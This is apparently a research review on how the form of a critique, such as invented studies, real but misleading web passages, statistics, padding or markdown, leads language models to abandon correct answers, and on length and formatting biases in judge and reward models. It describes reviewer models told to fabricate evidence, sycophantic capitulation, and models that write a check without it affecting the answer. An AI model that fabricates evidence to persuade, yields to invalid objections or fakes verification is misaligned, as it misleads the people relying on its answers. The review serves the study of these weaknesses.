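One study compared two styles of deceptive critique. The scholarly reviewer's instructions suggested tactics such as citing misleading studies and statistics, naming fictional experts and raising unlikely exceptions. The conversational reviewer's instructions suggested lines such as "Are you sure about this?" followed by a reason. Both reviewers could make up facts.

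One version of each reviewer objected only to right answers, so accuracy could only fall. Dividing that fall by the starting accuracy gives the flip rate. The table shows the rate for the scholarly critique first and the conversational one second. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level ones, and WinoGrande tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

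| Author model | ARC Challenge | GPQA Diamond | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% / 33% | 55% / 39% | 38% / 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 30% / 30% | 66% / 74% | 52% / 60% |
| GPT-4o | 45% / 36% | 58% / 60% | 63% / 54% |
| o3-mini | 5% / 12% | 27% / 29% | 10% / 29% |
| o4-mini | 3% / 7% | 15% / 21% | 7% / 21% |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, and they kept far more of their right answers than the other three. Ming and colleagues conclude that neither style had a consistent advantage. That is true across all five models, but the conversational style hurt both reasoning models more on these three tests and on a fourth, SimpleQA. On WinoGrande, it flipped about three times as many of their answers as the other style did.

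So the scholarly style, with its invented studies, was less effective than the other style against the models that reason most carefully. Those models may have detected that the studies were invented, or a specific claim may be easier to refute than a vague doubt. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two reviewers also made different arguments.

On ARC Challenge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 20.5 points when a reviewer replied with a stock phrase expressing doubt, whether or not the answer was right. It fell by 41.9 points when the reviewer instead sent a scholarly critique with invented evidence. Qwen2.5 lost about 6 points with the stock phrase and 27.3 with the critique. When the reviewer objected only to right answers, o4-mini lost about 5 points with the stock phrase and 3.0 with the critique, so the invented evidence did not make the objection more effective against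 that model.

The quality of the invented studies mattered against a weaker model. When GPT-4.1 replaced Qwen2.5 as the scholarly reviewer, Qwen's flip rate rose from 30% to 40% on ARC Challenge and from 52% to 74% on WinoGrande. With the conversational reviewer, the same switch changed the flip rate by less than 2 percentage points on either test. A stronger model may be better at inventing plausible studies. Scholarly tone alone probably doesn't explain the increase, since Qwen can imitate the tone too.

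### When the source is real

Ming and colleagues also built WAFER-QA, a set of questions with critiques that quote real web pages. GPT-4.1 searched three times per candidate question for evidence supporting an answer other than the official one, and the researchers kept the question only if every search found something plausible. This left 574 questions that come with a passage containing the answer and 708 that don't.

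One question is which product manufacturers can make using petroleum as a raw material. The official answer is plastic soda bottles. The critique's answer is aluminium cans, based on a page about a refinery that turns crude oil into calcined coke, which smelters use to produce aluminium. The page is real and the fact is relevant, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because coke is used up in making the metal and isn't what a can is made of.

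Most of the models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, lost more than 50% of their accuracy after a single critique of this kind. Only o4-mini did better. By contrast, o3-mini had changed just 5% of its right answers on ARC Challenge after scholarly critiques with invented studies. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because WAFER-QA contains only questions for which somebody can make a case against the official answer, but they suggest that a model that can reject invented evidence may still change its answer when shown a real passage.

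In a separate test, a reviewer objected in every one of four rounds. The paper doesn't say that these critiques drew on web evidence. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 rose and fell from round to round, and one of their most common patterns was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The accuracy of the reasoning model o4-mini stayed much steadier.

A model that always gave in to the reviewer would produce this zigzag, because the reviewer also objects to the wrong answer and so sends the model back to the right one. Its accuracy would be high after an even number of rounds and low after an odd number, so its score after four rounds is a poor measure of its judgement.

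It can be reasonable for an author model to give way to a real source, depending on how the reviewer found it. Suppose the model correctly answers 80% of questions of a certain type, and a fair-minded reviewer finds a credible source against 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Over 100 questions, the reviewer raises 12 justified objections and 8 mistaken ones, so a model that receives one should doubt its answer.

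Now suppose the reviewer is told to find fault with every answer, and objects to 60% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones. It again makes 12 justified objections, but now makes 40 mistaken ones. Even if both reviewers send the same page with the same citation, the author model should usually reconsider its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

The WAFER-QA reviewer is an extreme example of the second kind, because the researchers chose questions for which contrary evidence existed. They didn't tell the author models this, so a model that changed its answer on a question without a passage may have responded sensibly to what it knew. Changing the answer was more clearly a failure on questions with a passage, since the passage settles the answer and a web page about something else shouldn't override it.

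In another test, Ming and colleagues explicitly invited the models to give more than one answer if the evidence warranted it. The models acknowledged the ambiguity in only 14% to 27% of cases when the reviewer objected to every answer, and in 8% to 15% when it objected only to right answers. Mostly they still chose one answer, although saying that the sources disagreed would have been more accurate for some of these questions.

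WAFER-QA therefore provides good evidence that passages from real pages sway author models. It does not separately measure the effect of the citation, which would require showing the same passage once with its source and once as the reviewer's own statement.

### Rewriting an argument with statistics

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, came closer to a controlled test of form. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research, and whether short texts contained implicit hatred. They then pressed each model over four rounds to accept the opposite answer, by repeating the claim or by using logical, emotional or credibility appeals. After every round they asked the question again in a separate prompt, so that polite agreement in the conversation didn't count as a changed answer.

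GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages and rewrote them in two ways, once adding statistics and once making the tone more polite. The polite version is a useful control because it was also rewritten but gained no statistics. The table shows how much each rewrite changed the flip rate after four rounds, in percentage points compared with the original messages. The figure for statistics comes first and the one for politeness second. A minus sign means the model gave up fewer right answers.

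| Author model | General knowledge | Medical research | Implicit hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.4 / +4.4 | +14.7 / +10.5 | +1.4 / −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +2.2 / +2.9 | +7.4 / +4.8 | −2.1 / −6.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −14.7 / −19.2 | −8.7 / −10.3 | −19.2 / −8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.0 / −12.8 | −16.8 / −18.9 | −23.4 / −28.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −1.6 / −2.3 | +3.3 / +0.8 | −6.2 / −18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | −5.7 / −0.1 | +1.3 / −4.3 | −11.7 / −23.5 |

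Adding statistics made the messages less effective in 11 of the 18 cases and lowered the flip rate by about 5 percentage points on average. The polite rewrite lowered it by almost 8 points. Much of the drop seen with statistics may therefore come from rewriting the message, which could have softened a blunt original. The flip rate was about 2 points higher with the statistical version than with the polite one.

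Statistics seem persuasive only in medical research. In that subject, the statistical version flipped more answers than the polite version in all six models, by 1.6 to 5.6 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini also flipped much more often after the statistical messages than after the originals (71.8% against 57.1%). Figures may well have more effect in this field if models have learned to associate medical claims with them.

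Even this is uncertain, because the large effects don't recur elsewhere in the paper. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller set of questions, drawn from those on which the models had already given way under at least one condition. In the repeat, the flip rates for the original and statistical messages differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in any subject for every model except Qwen 2.5-72B. For GPT-4o-mini on medical research, the difference shrank from 14.7 to 1.4 points. The figures for Qwen 2.5-72B vary between the paper's tables, although the direction of the effect stays the same.

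An annotator who reviewed a sample of the messages found some whose invented statistics contradicted each other, and a capable model could use such an error to reject the whole argument. Statistics also add content to an argument. "Ninety-two per cent of trials found this" is a more specific claim than "trials found this", so a model that gives it more weight isn't responding to form alone.

### What the reference adds to the sentence

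None of these experiments added only a reference to a fixed objection and counted how many right answers the author model abandoned. Khurana and colleagues added only an author, a publication and a year, but to claims rather than objections. Citing just a name and a date caused the fewest errors of any format in six of the seven models, and sometimes fewer than no citation at all. Opening with "According to" and the source was usually among the formats that caused the most errors. Adding a reference at the end of an objection such as "you should not subtract the 6" may therefore have very little effect. Presenting the whole objection as somebody else's finding could have more, though not necessarily in the reviewer's favor.

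The strongest effects in these studies came from material accompanying the reference, such as a quoted passage, an abstract or an invented finding. Each gives an author model another reason, possibly a false one, to accept the objection. The fabricated citations in Yin and colleagues' test of judge models also came with scholarly wording.

Like jargon, a bare reference is probably most persuasive when the author model can't work out the answer itself, as with a question about the side effects of a rare drug. The large gap between algebra and medicine in *SycEval* is consistent with this, although the algebra rebuttals also contained citations and the gap would probably exist without them.

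## Do the length and formatting biases of judge models carry over to author models?

Findings about padding and formatting in judge models are useful here only if a model that favours long or neatly formatted texts as a judge is also more easily persuaded by long or neatly formatted critiques as an author. That is plausible, since one model can play both roles. But the size of a judge's bias can change a lot with the wording of its prompt, so there is little reason to expect the bias to be the same size when the model is an author.

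### How researchers found verbosity bias

In 2023, researchers began using language models as a cheap substitute for people who rate chatbot answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these judges prefer padded answers. The researchers took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They then inserted the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five points became ten, with the first five rephrasing the last five. A judge failed this "repetitive list" test if it rated the padded answer above the original.

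Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, while GPT-4 failed on only 2. The judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the padding caused the failures. The sample is small and the models are long out of date, but the test is useful because repetition makes an answer longer without adding reasons.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran into the same bias while trying to improve debates between models. Two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story, and a judge that could not read the story picked the winner. One way the researchers tried to improve the arguments was to have another model criticise them and then revise them. The revised arguments won more often, but they were much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were any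 stronger.

They therefore ran a tournament between six debaters, using Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, which covered 291 questions. From the results, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

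of their debates, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them. The ratings rose with the word limit.

Khan and colleagues took this to mean that the judge preferred longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. But the ratings combine debates in which a debater was right with debates in which it was wrong, so they show only that longer arguments won more often. A debater with 300 words can also quote more of the story, so some of the advantage may come from extra evidence. For their main experiments, the researchers asked for arguments of about 100 words and threw out any under 70 or over 150.

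*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of form with CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. The verbosity test uses 500 questions in mathematics and science. For each question, a judge compares two answers. A language model then lengthens one answer while trying to preserve its meaning, and the judge compares the pair again. In one example, both answers correctly calculate a dot product as 11, but the lengthened one describes each multiplication in a sentence.

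The citation test works the same way on 150 pairs, except that the language model adds a citation of an invented book to one answer. In the researchers' example, the model backs the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 with a reference to page 143 of a book on comparing decimals. In both tests, the judge's score is its robustness rate, or how often its verdict stays the same after the edit. Ye and colleagues report that even advanced models showed significant biases on some tasks.

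The same design would work for critiques, with an author model receiving two versions of the same objection. But if the edited answer was already losing, the verdict can change only in its favour, so a judge that penalises citations would look as robust as one that is unaffected by them.

### Padding and markdown in five later judges

Later judge models differ in how they respond to padding. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B between April and June 2025, so these are not current models either.

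For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expanded version that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. In 16 pairs the "expanded" answer actually came out shorter, so Soumik scored each verdict by which text was really longer. The expected verdict was always a tie, and the bias score is

$$b = P(\text{longer text preferred}) - P(\text{shorter text preferred}).$$

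The score runs from −1 to +1. If a judge prefers the longer text in 60% of pairs, prefers the shorter one in 20%, and calls the rest ties, its score is +0.40.

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. In these pairs, a judge should prefer the longer text because it is complete. The table shows the bias score on padded pairs with three prompts (plain, step-by-step and combined), then how often the judge chose the complete text with the plain prompt. The step-by-step prompt asks for an analysis before the verdict. The combined prompt also asks for scores on five criteria, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. If its two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie.

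| Judge model | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, step by step | Padding, combined | Complete text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 25 of 25 |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured the padded text, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter text. Nearly all verdicts favoured the complete text over the cut one. The first three judges may have chosen the complete text simply because it was longer. That explanation is less likely for Claude and GPT-4o, since neither clearly favoured the longer text when the extra length was padding.

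Claude's bias against padding is uncertain, though. On 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means only six more verdicts against padding than for it, which could be chance unless Claude called most of the pairs ties. Its score was also positive with both of the other prompts. Only the scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the plain prompt are large enough to rule out chance regardless of the number of ties. Some of the elaboration may also have been helpful, and preferring helpful elaboration to a 64-word answer isn't a mistake.

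The prompts changed the size of the bias much more than the judges' ranking. Llama had the highest score with all three prompts, followed by the two Gemini models, then GPT-4o and Claude. So if anything carries over to author models, it is more likely to be which models are most sensitive to length than how large the effect is.

Soumik designed the elaborate prompts as remedies for bias, but he judged their success by how often the verdicts matched people's on 400 other comparisons. He tested four remedies on each of the five judges, so one of the 20 tests was likely to look significant by chance. He therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on until one exceeds its threshold.

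The combined prompt's gains remained significant after the correction for two judges. Agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The step-by-step prompt raised Claude's agreement to 65.2%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this gain is significant after the correction, apparently because Soumik used two tests. His regression gives a p-value of 0.0009, which is below the third threshold of 0.0028. McNemar's test, which counts only the comparisons where the two prompts led to different results, gives 0.004, which is above it.

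The combined prompt raised the length bias score for four of the five judges, including the two whose agreement with people it clearly improved. People may themselves like longer answers, so a judge can become more biased towards length as it agrees with them more. Soumik found no remedy that reduced verbosity bias in all the judges.

Layout had a larger effect than padding. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type). Averaged over both orders of presentation, the scores in favour of markdown were +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two people, one of them Soumik, preferred markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of cases. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics but had no overall preference in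 creative writing.

These scores seem to conflict with the test by Yin and colleagues, in which judges picked a polished wrong solution over a plain right one in at most 8.8% of pairs. However, the two tests used different judges and gave them different choices. The texts in each of Soumik's pairs had the same content, so a judge that didn't call a tie could choose only on form, whereas one solution in each of Yin's pairs had the wrong answer. Formatting may therefore influence judges strongly when two texts seem equally good, but very little when a judge can see that one is wrong.

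### Expert approval and persuasive wording

An appeal to authority also seems to have little effect on the score of a wrong solution. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, and had people check the solutions. Judge models scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an endorsement such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly."

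In the researchers' detailed results, which cover four judges on the six benchmarks, the endorsement raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases. The average increase in those 18 cases was 2.49%. The effect depended heavily on the judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average score given by GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 4.20 to 4.45, while the average given by Qwen 2.5 72B rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. On another benchmark, the endorsement slightly lowered Qwen's scores.

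Scores this high for wrong solutions suggest that the judges had already missed most of the errors or given them little weight before the endorsement appeared. The endorsement is also a claim about the solution that, if true, would be a fair reason for a higher score. Hwang and colleagues tested only wrong solutions, so their results can't show whether the endorsement made the judges worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones or just raised their scores for all solutions.

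In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the content of the argument more tightly. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Of the proposed answers, 84 were right and 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer alone and with several kinds of explanation.

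The explanations included a plain justification and the reasoning that a model had written while producing the answer. The persuasive versions were rewrites of that reasoning using 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts, with instructions to keep the original evidence. All of these were 80 to 100 words long, so length hardly varied. The controls were a generic paragraph with no information about the image and an explanation from a different question.

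| Explanation with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic paragraph | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Explanation of something else | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A relevant explanation shifted the judges' criterion towards acceptance, so they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Their average d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the additional right answers they accepted made up for most of the additional wrong ones. On average, persuasive wording added nothing to the effect of a plain justification.

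Three models, two of which were also among the 14 judges, rated from 1 to 5 how much persuasive rhetoric each technique had produced. Across the 41 techniques, these ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with how much each technique lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers. Threats had the highest rating and lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 percentage points, while packing the text with information had the lowest rating and lowered it by 14.4 points. Appeals to experts lowered it by 13.9 points and appeals to authorities by 11.8, compared with 12.7 for the plain justification.

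None of the techniques had an average rating above 3, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of more extreme rhetoric. The judges also agreed little on which techniques worked best, and averaging over them could hide effects on individual models. Still, this is the cleanest of these comparisons because the evidence and length stayed roughly the same while the wording changed.

The generic paragraph made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, whereas blank filler in Zhao and colleagues' experiment made a small model much more likely to adopt a wrong one. These results don't contradict each other, because the filler accompanied a real argument and the model could reply only with a letter. But the difference is a reason not to assume that extra text always persuades.

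### From judging an answer to defending one

Judge models and author models both have to decide whether to believe a text that someone else wrote, often without being able to look anything up. A model that has learned to treat length or neat layout as a sign of quality could do so in either role.

A judge in a padding test chooses between two equally good texts, but an author model that starts out right receives a wrong objection, so the objection's form has to outweigh its worse content. A judge's score of +0.44 on padded pairs therefore probably overstates how much padding would help a wrong critique. The comparison is fairer when the author model can't tell whether its answer or the objection is correct, because the two then seem about equally good to it.

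Knowing the right answer helps a judge reject wrong ones, but it can still make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe a simple mathematics problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly, yet it misjudged the answers it was given to the same problem. Cai and colleagues included 70 easy questions, which their judges answered correctly 93% of the time. The judges rejected 84% of wrong answers to these questions when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one. An author model that has just answered correctly is in a similar position, so it too may sometimes accept a wrong critique of its answer. In both studies, though, the texts included reasons or worked answers, so their form may not be what misled the judges.

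If an author model favours the longer of two texts, the length of its own answer should also matter. A long critique should be more effective against a short answer, and a long answer should be harder to overturn with a short critique. There is a hint of this in Huang and Zhang's experiment, where filler in a model's earlier answer helped it to keep its verdict. The experiments on longer critiques could not detect such an effect because they varied the length of the critique but not of the answer.

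A model may also be more compliant in conversation than as a judge, as most were in Kim and Khashabi's experiment. Length and formatting could then matter less, because a model that already yields to a one-line objection can't yield much more to a page of text. They could also matter more, if a model inclined to agree concedes more readily when a critique offers a respectable reason to do so.

Finally, a small bias can raise a judge's score slightly, but an author model has to either keep its answer or change it. Suppose a model revises its answer only when an objection seems at least 60% likely to be right, and an expert's endorsement adds two percentage points to that estimate. The endorsement would change the outcome for an objection at 59%, but not for one at 30%. The number of extra revisions therefore depends on how many objections fall just short of the threshold, which can't be worked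 out from an average score. The rise of about 2.5% that Hwang and colleagues found could correspond to many extra revisions or almost none.

### What would count as transfer

Testing whether judge biases carry over would require the same models in both roles. An experimenter could first measure each model's bias as a judge, using plain and padded versions of the same texts. The model would then answer questions and receive plain and padded versions of the same invalid critiques, to measure how much padding changes how often it abandons its answers. If judge biases carry over, the models with the strongest bias as judges should also show the largest increase.

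The experiment should also include sound critiques, because the results from Cai and colleagues suggest that anything that makes a text more convincing may increase acceptance of both right and wrong claims. If so, ΔF would rise with little change in discrimination.

The number of models also affects how strong a correlation must be to be statistically significant. At the 5% level, it must exceed 0.88 with five models, as in Soumik's study, and 0.53 with 14. In Cai and colleagues' study, the judges that were most swayed by plain explanations in the main test also tended to be the most swayed on a separate set of images (a correlation of 0.77, with 12 judges) and by explanations from a different model (0.90). Both correlations are well above 0.53, so susceptibility seems to be a fairly stable trait among judges. It is still an open question whether the same models are also susceptible as authors.

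A correlation could still have another cause, such as general ability, since weaker models may be worse at both tasks. A stronger test would be to reduce a model's length bias as a judge, through training or a change of prompt, and then check whether longer critiques also sway it less as an author.

None of these studies measured whether the biases of judge models carry over to author models. Kim and Khashabi came close by testing the same eight models as judges and in conversation, but they shortened the arguments only in conversation. Yin and colleagues varied the form of the answers but used their models only as judges.

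Comparing models across separate studies provides only one piece of weak evidence. Llama 3.3-70B was the judge that favored padding most in Soumik's tests, whatever the prompt. In *Who Flips?*, the same model's flip rate rose by only 2.7 points when arguments were ten sentences long instead of one, compared with roughly 10 points for the two small Qwen models. Evidently, a model that strongly favors length as a judge doesn't necessarily respond strongly to longer arguments as an author. But the longer arguments were not mere padding, and one model isn't enough to establish whether the two tendencies usually go together.

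## Why would a model respond to the form of a critique at all?

Writing a false claim in LaTeX doesn't make it true, so a model that always checked the claim would not be affected by its form. But author models can't always check, and don't always check when they can. Form might then affect them because it is a reasonable clue to whether a critique is sound, because training on human preferences made them favor it, or because a long or dense critique contains more than they examine. These explanations could all be true, but they predict different results for base models, valid critiques and questions whose answers are easy to check.

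### Form as a clue to soundness

Someone who can write an objection as an equation has often worked it out, so in ordinary writing an equation may be weak evidence that the objection is sound. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such evidence should change a belief. If V means that the critique is valid and E that it contains an equation, then

$$\frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(\text{not } V \mid E)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(E \mid \text{not } V)}.$$

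The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the feature appears in valid critiques with how often it appears in invalid ones.

Suppose 40% of valid critiques and 20% of invalid ones contain an equation, a likelihood ratio of 2. An author model that gives a critique a 50% chance of being valid should then raise that to 67% when it sees an equation, because the odds move from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. If there is no equation, it should lower the chance to 43%, because 60% of valid critiques and 80% of invalid ones lack an equation, a ratio of 0.75.

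Now suppose that a reviewer model adds equations to 40% of its valid critiques and 40% of its invalid ones. The ratio is then 1, so equations should leave the author model's belief that a critique is valid at 50%. An author model that had learned the ratio of 2 from textbooks and forums would still raise its belief to 67%. Author models can easily make this mistake in an experiment on form, because the researcher adds the feature regardless of whether the objection is sound and doesn't tell them so.

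The clue also loses its value once the author model has checked the claim. If the model has tested the reviewer's equation in the counting example and found it false, it no longer matters that the reviewer wrote the claim as an equation.

There is some evidence that models weigh clues of this general kind, though it concerns the standing of a source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models from five families, including some base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The researchers put a claim such as "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it shifted the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) between the model's own answer and the named one.

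Base models already gave a professor more weight than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons for each model family and each of four sets of questions, and the base and released models agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. But the differences were small in base models. The odds of the named answer were about 2.7 times as high after a professor's statement as after the sentence "One of the listed options is B". Across the models, that bare mention had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so much of the shift came from naming the letter.

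By Bayes' rule, a clue should shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting belief. A likelihood ratio of 2, for example, always adds 0.69. Yao and colleagues found something close to this when the claim came before the question. The shift varied by at most a factor of two or three between a model's least and most firmly held answers, while the lead of the model's own answer grew several-fold, so firmly held answers rarely flipped.

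The pattern did not hold in conversation. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, the OLMo-2 assistants gave up all of their most firmly held correct answers, and those from Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave up nearly all of theirs. The Qwen2.5 assistant gave up only about a quarter. Yao and colleagues call this compliance rather than an update on evidence. A very large shift in log-odds could produce the same reversals, but a plain "I think" would not justify one. An author model receives its critique in conversation, so reasonable inference probably explains only some of its concessions.

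A clue such as length can also be misleading. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that longer responses on six mathematics benchmarks were more likely to be wrong, especially those over 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong because the model ran out of space, but the pattern also held for complete responses. It was stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) than in models trained on worked solutions. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports the same pattern for the ten best models on a set of chemistry questions.

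*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares responses to problems of similar difficulty and finds that the correct ones used fewer tokens. This suggests that the link between length and mistakes isn't only due to hard problems, which lead to more of both. The correct responses devoted a larger share of their length to planning and verification, while the wrong ones devoted more to trying different approaches.

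If critiques followed this pattern, padding ought to make an author model more doubtful of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of valid critiques and 45% of invalid ones ran past 300 words. The likelihood ratio for a long critique would be 2/3, so a model that had put the chance of the critique being valid at 50% should lower it to 40%. The most stable models in *Who Flips?* flipped slightly less often after longer arguments, as if they had learned something like this. However, the responses in these studies are solutions, not critiques, and much of their length comes from the search for an answer. A reviewer model may send only its conclusion, and a prompt can fix the critique's length in advance.

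### What preference training rewards

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in stages. They train it on examples of instructions with good answers, and then on people's choices between pairs of answers. Often they use these choices to build a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and train the assistant to write answers that score highly. If W(Q, R) is the score of answer R to question Q, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the first of two answers is

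$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(W(Q, R_1) - W(Q, R_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The reward model learns which answer people chose but not why. If the chosen answers tend to contain lists, it can predict people's choices better by scoring answers with lists higher, even if people chose those answers for some other quality.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such patterns in 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train many reward models. When only one answer had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the formula would give structure a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 and jargon a bonus of 0.18.

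The researchers then tested five features one at a time: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each one, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Four reward models scored the two versions, three chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

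The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. Their preference for jargon did not match human taste, and on both jargon and vagueness they disagreed with people more often than random choice would. On structure they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists about as much as the models did.

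A small advantage for jargon in the training data seems to have become a much larger preference in the reward models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplify such patterns. But reward models start out as pretrained language models, so some of the preference may come from earlier training. The result for length is also harder to interpret, because the rewrites can add content. In the published example, the longer answer about exercise mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, which the short one does not.

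To correct the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner labelled as better. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, where the researchers think the training overcorrected. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

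The correction shows that preference data can reduce a reward model's bias toward jargon, but not that preference data caused the bias. In the new pairs, jargon appears only in the rejected answers, so the reward model may also have learned to penalise jargon in general, including precise terms that identify an error.

A reward model's preference for lists and technical terms also doesn't establish that an author model will find them convincing in a critique. The reward model scores the answers an assistant writes, so training with it encourages the assistant to use lists and technical terms, but doesn't directly teach it to believe text by others that contains them. That might follow if a model judges quality the same way when reading as when writing, but Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test this.

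Preference training could also make a model concede to every objection, whatever its form. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and that people and preference models sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a truthful one. Such a tendency would raise the flip rate for plain and embellished critiques alike, so it doesn't explain why a model would respond to form.

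### The cost of checking

An author model may also check only part of a critique. If a critique makes ten statements, one of them false, and the model checks three at random, it will miss the false one 70% of the time. If the critique made only three statements, the model would always find the false one. But if five of the ten were false, the model would miss all five only about 8% of the time.

On this account, length helps an invalid critique only when the added statements are true. The padding in the counting example is true, since the objection correctly counts the multiples of 3 and of 5 before it gives the false instruction. Adding more bad reasons should make a critique easier to reject. Real models don't check statements at random, though, and a model that goes straight to the disputed step would ignore the padding.

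The evidence for this explanation comes from the reasoning that models write while solving problems, not from their responses to critiques. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that longer reasoning contained more checking relative to the steps that led to the solution (a correlation of 0.53). Models therefore vary in how much they check, and checking makes up a good part of the extra length.

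Models sometimes appear to check their work when the check has no effect on the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 pieces of reasoning that failed on counting tasks. In 434 of them, or 62%, the number given could not have come from the visible reasoning. Sometimes the model named a number before counting anything and then confirmed that number. An author model could likewise write that it has rechecked the step a critique disputes and then accept whatever the reviewer said.

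More reasoning doesn't always help, either. On counting tasks beyond the models' reliable range, the median successful attempt used about 2,100 tokens, while the median attempt that gave a wrong number used about 2,700. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that models often reach the right answer early, keep reasoning, and sometimes abandon it. A long critique might therefore do harm by prompting a model to reconsider work that was already correct.

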